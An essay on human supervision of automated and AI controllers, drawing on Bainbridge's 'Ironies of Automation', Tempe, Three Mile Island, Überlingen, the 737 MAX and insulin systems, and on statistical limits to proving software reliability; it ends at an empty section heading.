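The Tempe operator had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. Thirty-five years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a person in that job would be likely to fail. She wrote mainly about process plants under conventional computer control.

Bainbridge began with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. The first difficulty is watching. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely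 faults and that an automatic alarm must do it. The monitoring problem remains, however, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over is even harder than monitoring, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator needs more skill than in normal running, yet manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator may correct too strongly and set the process swinging, then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Somebody who takes over from an automatic system in a hurry also has minimal information about the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An automatic controller can also compensate for a growing fault so well that nobody sees a trend until the fault is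 beyond control.

Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, a supervisor who works 1,700 hours a year would see a real failure about once every six years. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have.

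Her paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The research she cites on manual skill compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so it shows that skill matters but not how fast an expert loses it. Her reasoning about monitoring, however, seems to apply even more strongly to learned controllers. She observed that if a computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. An engineer could at least work through the fixed rules of a 1983 controller afterwards, but can do much less of this with a neural network.

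Later researchers called the monitoring problem *automation complacency*, meaning that people watch an automatic system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB's review of this research covers experiments with simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, as well as aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. One consistent finding is that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. The Board wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures. It treated the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because she was streaming a video from the start of the trip, against company rules, and the Board described her longest glance as deliberate.

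Complacency can offset part of the safety gained from a better controller. Suppose the supervisor of a mediocre controller misses one dangerous failure in ten. A better controller fails a tenth as often, but its supervisor has become less watchful and misses half of the failures. Accidents then fall by a factor of two. The better controller is still worth having, but an engineer who assumed the old miss rate would expect accidents to fall by a factor of ten.

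A related problem is *automation bias*, in which a person accepts a wrong recommendation without checking it, or does nothing because the machine gave no warning. Telling people to check everything does not easily fix this. Bainbridge described a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their workload.

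### What the experiments measured

The average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. In studies that tested both long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Much of the variation therefore reflects how long drivers chose to take, so a slow average from an experiment with little urgency is poor evidence that they could not have reacted faster.

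Comparisons within studies are the best guide to cause, because everything else stays the same. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over than the first, a large gain from one rehearsal that gives some support to Bainbridge's point about practice. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert by sound or vibration than to a purely visual one, though only a handful of studies tested this. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

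There are good reasons not to use 2.72 seconds as a design figure. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and nearly all the rest used driving simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. Most participants were also using automation that did not require them to watch the road. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the pooled analysis, pointed out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from those outliers. They added that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Grabbing the wheel in one second and swerving into the next lane would count as a fast takeover.

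Another pooled analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covered 51 studies and linked takeover alerts to a 64.7% reduction in takeover time. It linked head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, to a 14.8% reduction. Alerts had a much smaller effect in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, saving only 0.58 seconds. Still, both analyses found faster takeovers with alerts, and the Tempe case is consistent with that finding. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system alerted the same distracted operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later.

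The formaldehyde experiment is one of the better recent tests of whether AI helps in control rooms. Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Participants were split into four groups with increasing support. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had prioritised alarms that filtered out the less important ones, and the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper. The fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and gave shortened recovery steps.

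In the two simpler scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. In the hardest scenario, an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not clearly improve on any other measure, including the error rate. Simple alarm prioritisation seemed to help there, as the second group kept the reactor stable for longer than the first and made fewer errors.

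With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of AI in the hard scenario. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons, so the difference in error rate between the first two groups (p = 0.034) could be due to chance. The participants were students in a simulator, and experienced operators on a night shift might perform differently. The experiment tested different amounts of support, not what happens when the AI's advice is wrong, so it provides little evidence about automation bias. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that AI advice will help most in the emergencies where people need it most.

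### What people contribute, and how design can help

People are much more useful when a problem develops over minutes or hours. Mussi and colleagues describe railway control rooms where dispatchers have minutes to respond to an accident or technical failure, and up to a few hours to reroute trains around an obstruction. A dispatcher can check an AI's proposed timetable against priorities and circumstances that nobody gave the AI. Grid operators also have to allow for storms, protests and large public events. These are accounts from within the industries, not measurements, but they describe a real limit of automation, since an automated controller cannot account for information it doesn't receive.

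Human supervisors are also good at dealing with unfamiliar faults. Bainbridge noted that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants expect their operators to fill the gaps. The hospital physicist at Tyler did this when he reproduced the Therac-25's data-entry fault, but only after the second overdose, when he had time to experiment.

A person can also act as a check on the sensors. At Tempe the software kept changing its classification of the object between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, while a driver looking at the road would very likely have seen a woman with a bicycle. Human eyes fail for different reasons than radar or lidar, so one fault is less likely to defeat both. This benefit disappears if the supervisor has only the AI's sensor data to go on. Bainbridge favoured a suggestion that control rooms show the main measurements on directly wired displays and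 use the computer's screens for detail, so that operators would still have the main measurements if the computer failed.

Uber's records include a case in which a human operator may have prevented a worse crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal crash, the company's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one of them, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That was better than a head-on collision, although nobody can be sure what the software would have done. The count leaves out any takeover that ended without contact, so it probably understates how often operators helped.

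After Tempe, Uber changed both the car and the operators' job. It moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second hold, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It put a second operator back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system immediately alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that the second operator and the live monitoring only began to address the oversight failures, and it had no data on how well they worked. Four hours is also much longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention, even if a busy road holds attention better than a quiet control panel.

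Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, having them practise on a simulator. Cheap simulators can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She argued that making operators write a log does not keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argued that making the computer fail more often on purpose, to keep people alert, would teach them not to trust it.

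Bainbridge based her advice on dividing work between operators and automatic systems on how fast a process can fail. If shutting down is simple and cheap, an automatic system should do it. Manual shutdown is acceptable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-rehearsed actions can gain time, and automatic equipment should take over some of them if there are too many for one person. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

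## Who has the final say when operator, AI and interlock disagree

Bainbridge's advice covers who should act first when a process fails, but not whose command counts when two commands conflict. The Volvo's brake unit at Tempe, for example, had no rule for choosing between them. Deciding whose command counts is also separate from deciding who watches, because a person can watch a machine closely without being able to stop it, and a small automatic function can have enough power to override two trained pilots.

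Where the hazard comes from a running machine, engineers commonly design the system so that the operator, the controller and the interlock can each stop it, but none of them alone can take it past the limit. If each missed one dangerous condition in ten, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same condition only once in 1,000. This design causes more unnecessary stops, because a false alarm from any of the three stops the machine. Operators sometimes have good reason to go past a limit, so well-run plants have bypass procedures that require more than one person's agreement.

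The rule assumes that stopping is safe, or at least far less harmful than carrying on. Suppose that p is the probability that a hazard is real, H is the harm if everybody ignores it, and S is the cost of stopping for nothing. Ignoring the warning costs p × H on average, and stopping costs (1 − p) × S, if a justified stop costs very little. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

p > S / (S + H)

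If a needless shutdown of a chemical plant costs $100,000 and an explosion costs $100 million, the plant should shut down whenever the probability of an explosion exceeds about 0.1%. An operator overruling the trip should therefore be at least 99.9% sure that it is false, and people in a control room full of alarms can rarely be that sure. But if a wrong stop does as much harm as the hazard, the threshold rises to 50%, the asymmetric rule loses its justification, and it matters a great deal who has the better information.

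### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater and automatically shut down within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. A relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water was escaping. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. Within a few minutes, the operators had shut down one pump and throttled the other.

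The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to steady the pressure. The level was rising, which they took to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance can cause a damaging surge in pressure. But water elsewhere in the system was boiling, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser while the reactor itself was running short. About half of the core eventually melted.

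The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed with earlier investigations that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained the fundamental causes. A first-hand account in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* supports the Commission's view. Eighteen months before the accident, the crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had turned off its emergency cooling pumps in response to similar symptoms because, the writer recalls, "we were told to do it that way".

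Applied literally, the asymmetric rule would give the wrong answer here, because the operators stopped the protective action. For a reactor that needs cooling after shutdown, the rule has to refer to the safe state instead of to stopping. Anybody may start the emergency pumps, but nobody should be able to turn them off on their judgement alone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) arrived at something close to this within about two weeks. Its first instruction, *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), came four days after the accident and told plants to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety features "without sufficient cause". This was too vague to help, since the operators at Three Mile Island thought they had sufficient cause. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), which covered reactors built by Westinghouse, replaced the phrase with conditions that an operator could check.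 Once low pressure had started the high-pressure pumps, they had to stay on until one of two things happened:

- both low-pressure injection pumps had been running for at least 20 minutes, with enough flow to keep the plant stable; or
- the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water in all the main coolant pipes was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If the operators could not maintain the 50°F margin after turning the pumps off, they had to turn them back on. The margin is a much better test than the pressuriser level because it shows directly whether the water is close to boiling. The NRC also told operators not to base decisions on a single indication when they could confirm it with another.

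The NRC allowed operators to override a safety feature only if letting it continue would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. Cold water injected at high pressure can put severe stress on hot steel.

Some of the automatic systems had the operators' mistake built into their hardware. At certain Westinghouse plants, emergency injection started only if pressure and pressuriser level were both low. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level could stay high and keep the pumps from starting. The NRC told these plants to set the level signal permanently to "low", so that low pressure alone would start injection. Giving the interlock the final say would not have helped much if its designers had misunderstood the accident the same way the crew had.

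Overrides also need to be visible to operators. Three months before the accident, the NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) described plants where staff overrode a safety signal to ventilate the reactor containment during normal running. This unintentionally stopped the ventilation valves from closing automatically. Nothing in the control room continuously indicated that automatic closing was disabled, and the operators did not know.

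### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, it issues coordinated orders, called resolution advisories, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

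| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts to order a descent to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew complies within about two seconds | TCAS orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the climb order; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
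| 29 | | Controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Neither aircraft had a safe state to go to, because neither could stop and staying level would have been as much a choice as climbing or descending. The asymmetric rule doesn't help in such a case.

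The controller's order was late but would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing. The two aircraft would also very probably have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. When several people have to act together, a rule that everyone knows and follows can matter more than choosing the best authority.

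Aviation did not have such a rule in 2002. The BFU found that international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this as a systemic cause. In a passage quoted by the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the BFU also concluded that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. A crew may have to disobey air traffic control to do so. According to another FlightGlobal article, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol held that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

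Pilots have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller in the final seconds. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, while the controller could not see which advisories it had issued. The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left. He was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights. With only 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision, there was little time for discussion.

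The danger was also known beforehand. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, described an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 flying towards each other at 7,000 feet. When they were less than five nautical miles apart, the controller told the 737 to descend, which turned out to be the opposite of the TCAS advisory.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final report CFG444/AZA 9117* describes a separate Swiss case in which a controller told a crew that he did not understand why TCAS was directing them to climb when the conflicting traffic was above them. The pilot answered that there was apparently traffic below him too, then wondered aloud whether his TCAS was at fault. A pilot does not have time to find out, so the decision to follow TCAS has to be made in advance, by rule, even though TCAS will occasionally be wrong.

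### The 737 MAX

On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function was wrong and the pilots needed to overrule it. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to improve handling when a pilot flew by hand with the flaps up and the nose high. It relied on a sensor measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

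When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor, a replacement fitted the day before, was reading about 21 degrees too high. The right sensor was working, but MCAS used only the left one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered with the trim switch on his control column, and a few seconds later MCAS started again. It activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain kept control. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly much shorter. About a minute later, the aircraft dived into the sea while the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 93 pounds, killing all 189 people on board.

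The pilots formally had the final say. Two switches in the cockpit cut off electric power to the stabiliser trim, and the crew of the previous flight had used them when the same fault appeared. But the flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS. The captain and first officer faced several warnings at once, including airspeed and altitude disagreements, and the first officer spent much of the flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. They never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, so their authority to override MCAS was of little use.

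Boeing's safety assessment assumed, in line with US guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists reliance on a single sensor among the investigators' nine contributing factors. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reported that a similar malfunction caused a second MAX to crash in Ethiopia five months later, killing all 157 people on board, and led to the type being grounded worldwide. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the stabiliser by hand.

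Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed, since the computer can't determine which of the two is faulty. MCAS now acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes limit its authority in proportion to the harm it could do if it failed.

### Hard limits and limits that yield

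Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to exceed an aircraft's limits. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements and, in normal operation, prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, manoeuvring at more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The computers of the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, discourage stalls and steep banks by making the controls heavier, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can still exceed the limits.

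Airbus's main reason for using hard limits is that they let the pilot use all of the aircraft's performance up to the limit. If a mountain appears ahead, an A320 pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and get close to the best climb the aircraft can manage. A pilot without this protection has to find the stall limit by feel and will probably stay well short of it or go past it.

Boeing's case rests on emergencies that the designers did not foresee. A pilot about to hit the ground might reasonably accept a bent airframe, and only the pilot can recognize that choice. Defenders of this view often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling out at about five times the force of gravity, far beyond the design limit, and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. The example is ambiguous because nobody knows whether a gentler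 recovery would also have worked, and Airbus-style limits might have prevented the loss of control.

Hard limits also depend on good measurements. Airbus computers normally compare three angle-of-attack sensors, which protects against a single sensor failure, and drop some protections if the data look unreliable. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions as it climbed away from Bilbao, and because those two agreed, the computers rejected the correct one. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later restored normal handling by switching off some air-data equipment, which made the computers drop the protection.

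MCAS doesn't fit Boeing's traditional approach very well. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption for MCAS because it was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still overrule MCAS, but not by pulling back, which was their natural reaction.

The argument for limits that yield is much weaker for an AI controller than for a pilot. A pilot may see something outside that the limit's designers never considered. An AI usually has only its sensor data, and nobody can check mid-flight whether it has a good reason to exceed the limit. Engineers can therefore reasonably give the same aircraft hard limits for the AI and yielding limits for the pilot.

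### Insulin, where stopping is safe for a time

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm, which acts as the controller whether or not it was learned from data. Too much insulin can make a person with type 1 diabetes confused or unconscious from low blood sugar. Too little lets acids called ketones build up until the person develops ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Low blood sugar can become dangerous in well under an hour, while ketoacidosis usually takes several hours to develop. Briefly stopping insulin delivery is therefore a good response to a suspected overdose, but leaving it off overnight is hazardous.

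Manufacturers divide the authority differently. The Omnipod 5 algorithm recalculates the dose every five minutes, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, and can raise, lower or pause delivery by itself. The user can turn it off and return to a preset programme. DEKA Loop adjusts the steady background (basal) dose by itself but gives a larger correction dose only if the user confirms it, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA clearances. The user is therefore on the loop for basal doses and in the loop for correction doses. The iLet, by contrast, determines its doses autonomously.

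DEKA Loop also has fixed limits. With help from a health care provider, the user sets a maximum basal rate, a maximum single dose and a glucose safety limit, which the FDA puts at between 67 and 110 mg/dL. The two maximums guard only against too much insulin. This makes sense because an overdose does harm much faster than a shortage, but it means that protection against too little insulin depends mostly on alarms and the user.

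A good test of any such design is how it handles sensor failure. The Omnipod 5 and the iLet both fall back on methods that worked tolerably well before their algorithms existed. If the Omnipod 5 algorithm receives no glucose data for 20 minutes, it keeps delivering insulin, but no more than the preset basal dose, until readings return. The iLet lets the user enter readings from a finger-prick meter, which keeps the dosing going for a limited time.

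Some automatic stops also end automatically. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for controllers that suspend insulin at specified glucose levels and later resume it, and in February 2026 the agency cleared Medtronic's version, which acts on predicted low glucose (*510(k) Clearance Letter*). At a chemical plant, HSE would want a special justification for a trip that resets itself. The justification for insulin is clear, because the patient may be asleep and the suspension could last until morning if somebody had to press a button to end it.

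In the main Omnipod 5 trial, 240 people used the system for about three months. Three had episodes of severe low blood sugar, which the investigators did not attribute to the automated dosing, and one child developed ketoacidosis. The suspected cause of the ketoacidosis was a failure at the infusion site, where the insulin enters the body. In such a failure, ordering more insulin has no effect, so the limits on the algorithm's dosing are irrelevant. Only a person can help, by noticing the problem and replacing the pump or injecting insulin with a syringe. The FDA considered the trial too small to measure differences in the rates of these rare events and said it would order a further study after the product went on sale.

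### Assigning authority

The final say should depend more on the quality of each party's information than on its general competence. The operators at Three Mile Island were trained professionals, but they had a misleading measurement. TCAS is a fairly simple device that had the right measurement for its one task. The designer should ask what each party can measure about the hazard and whether the same fault could mislead more than one of them, as it could if the AI and the interlock share a sensor.

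If a person would have too little time to understand the disagreement, someone has to decide beforehand who gets the final say, as aviation now does for TCAS. The automatic system can act first when there are minutes or hours for a person to review the action afterward and end it under set conditions, such as the NRC's 50°F margin.

How much evidence an automatic action needs depends on the consequences of a wrong stop and whether the system has a safe state. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown can act on one abnormal sensor reading, because a false trip is usually only expensive. A function that pushes an airliner's nose down must act only when sensors agree, have limited strength, and give pilots an obvious way to cancel it.

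| Situation | Reasonable division of authority |
|---|---|
| Stopping is cheap and leads to a safe state | Operator, AI and interlock can each stop the system; only a person can restart it, and only within the limits |
| The safe state needs continuing action, such as cooling | Each can start the action; a person can end it only when stated measurements allow |
| No safe state is within reach and seconds remain | One automatic instruction takes precedence, and everyone involved trains to follow it |
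| The protective action is itself dangerous if wrong | It acts only when independent sensors agree, with limited force, and the operator can easily cancel it |
| Stopping is safe only for a time | The stop expires or gives way to a modest preset action, and an alarm calls a person |

Giving an AI controller the power to stop a system carries little risk when stopping is safe, because a mistaken stop only interrupts production. Giving it the power to refuse a person's stop command is much harder to justify. The designer would have to show that stopping is dangerous, that the AI has better information about the danger than the person, and that the person could not be told in time.

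## Why a simple independent safeguard can be trusted further than the AI

Engineers can reasonably let an interlock overrule an AI controller that usually has far more information about the plant, because they can collect much stronger evidence about the interlock's reliability. A device with one sensor, one limit and one valve may be simple enough to check completely. The main evidence about a learned controller is its operating record, and a record without failures supports a weaker claim about reliability than most people expect.

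Suppose that a controller fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true probability could still be as high as 0.003.

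The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, a controller has to run for about three million hours (342 years) without a dangerous failure. A thousand identical controllers could do this in about four months if they run under the same range of conditions as the controllers in service. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

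Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. They also tried extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. For one experimental program, they calculated that the last bug that had to be removed would alone take about 340,000 years to find.

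Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see the program run for a billion hours without failing. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

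Cheap computing has since made far more simulated testing possible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and the program that checks the test results is correct. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

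Testing works much better for a trip than for a controller, because a trip only has to work when there is a demand. Showing that a trip misses no more than one demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free demands, which a simulator can often produce quickly. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, mention a plan to run about 50,000 test cases on the safety systems of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR. If there were no failures, the 3/n rule would support a claim of about one failure in 17,000 demands. The requirement for the reactor's combined safety systems was one in a billion, so testing alone may not provide enough evidence even for a protection system.

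### Retraining and changed conditions

A controller's record of running without failure may no longer apply once the controller is changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so operating hours from before a fix count as evidence only if engineers are confident that the fix introduced no new fault. A fix to a conventional program may change only a few lines, which a reviewer can read, but retraining can change every weight in a neural network, and nobody can read the weights to find out which behaviour has changed.

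A cautious assessor would therefore start counting again after each retraining. Suppose a manufacturer retrains its 1,000 identical controllers every month, and together they run for 730,000 hours between retrainings. Even after decades without an accident, the best bound the fleet can reach is 3/730,000, or about four failures per million hours. An assessor might give some credit for earlier versions, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and the problem looks at least as hard for neural networks.

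Freezing the weights avoids this but doesn't help when conditions change. A program's reliability always depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. A learned controller that did well with new pumps may do badly once they wear. It can also create unfamiliar conditions, for example by moving the plant to a more efficient operating point where there are few past measurements.

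Mechanical engineers deal with such uncertainty by adding a margin. They can test a vessel well above its working pressure, because a vessel that holds at the higher pressure will almost certainly hold at the lower one. This works only when failure depends on some identifiable stress. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent of extra pressure. A pressure trip is much easier to test, since a technician can raise its input slowly through the whole range and see where it acts.

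### Why two fallible channels do not simply multiply

If engineers cannot show that one AI is reliable enough, they might add a second to check it. Suppose each fails on one demand in 1,000, and the system fails only if both do. If the failures were independent, the system would fail on one demand in a million.

They are unlikely to be independent, because some demands are harder than others. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program from development team A fails on demand x, and θ_B(x) the same for team B. If the teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over all demands gives

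P(both fail) = average of (θ_A × θ_B) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the demands that are hard for one team also tend to be hard for the other.

For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each team's program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, as before. But both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent. Almost all of that 0.0001 comes from the covariance. The second program is still worth having, because the pair fails a tenth as often as either program alone.

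This model goes back to Eckhardt and Lee (1985), who treated the teams as interchangeable. The two difficulty functions are then the same, and the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods. If demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubted that anyone could be certain a particular pair had achieved this.

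The best-known experiment on whether separately developed programs fail independently is from 1986. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports tests of 27 separately developed versions of one program. According to Butler and Finelli, each version received a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence predicted, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other experiments had similar results. The programs were conventional, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be for neural networks. But two networks trained on the same plant records would probably both perform poorly in conditions that are rare in those records.

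Butler and Finelli pointed out that all such experiments can refute independence for fairly unreliable programs but cannot establish it for very reliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times worse, a test lasting 100 years would most likely still show no joint failure.

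N-version programming has become popular again because AI can write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. These versions may not fail independently, especially if a single language model wrote them all.

Engineers sometimes multiply two channels' failure probabilities even when the channels may not be independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a real licensing case in which a two-channel protection system had to fail on no more than one demand in a million. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other and multiplied them, arguing that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for some dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that there was no way to tell whether the pessimism about each channel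 offset the optimism of assuming independence.

They worked out what it would take to justify the claim, using channels with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. An assessor who sees a 10% chance that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would needs to observe 43,667 demands without a system failure. If the assessor puts that chance at 1%, 1,055 demands are enough. Both numbers are far below the three million that the 3/n rule would require if nothing were known about the channels, but the assessor has to justify the 10% or 1% figure.

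### A channel that may be perfect

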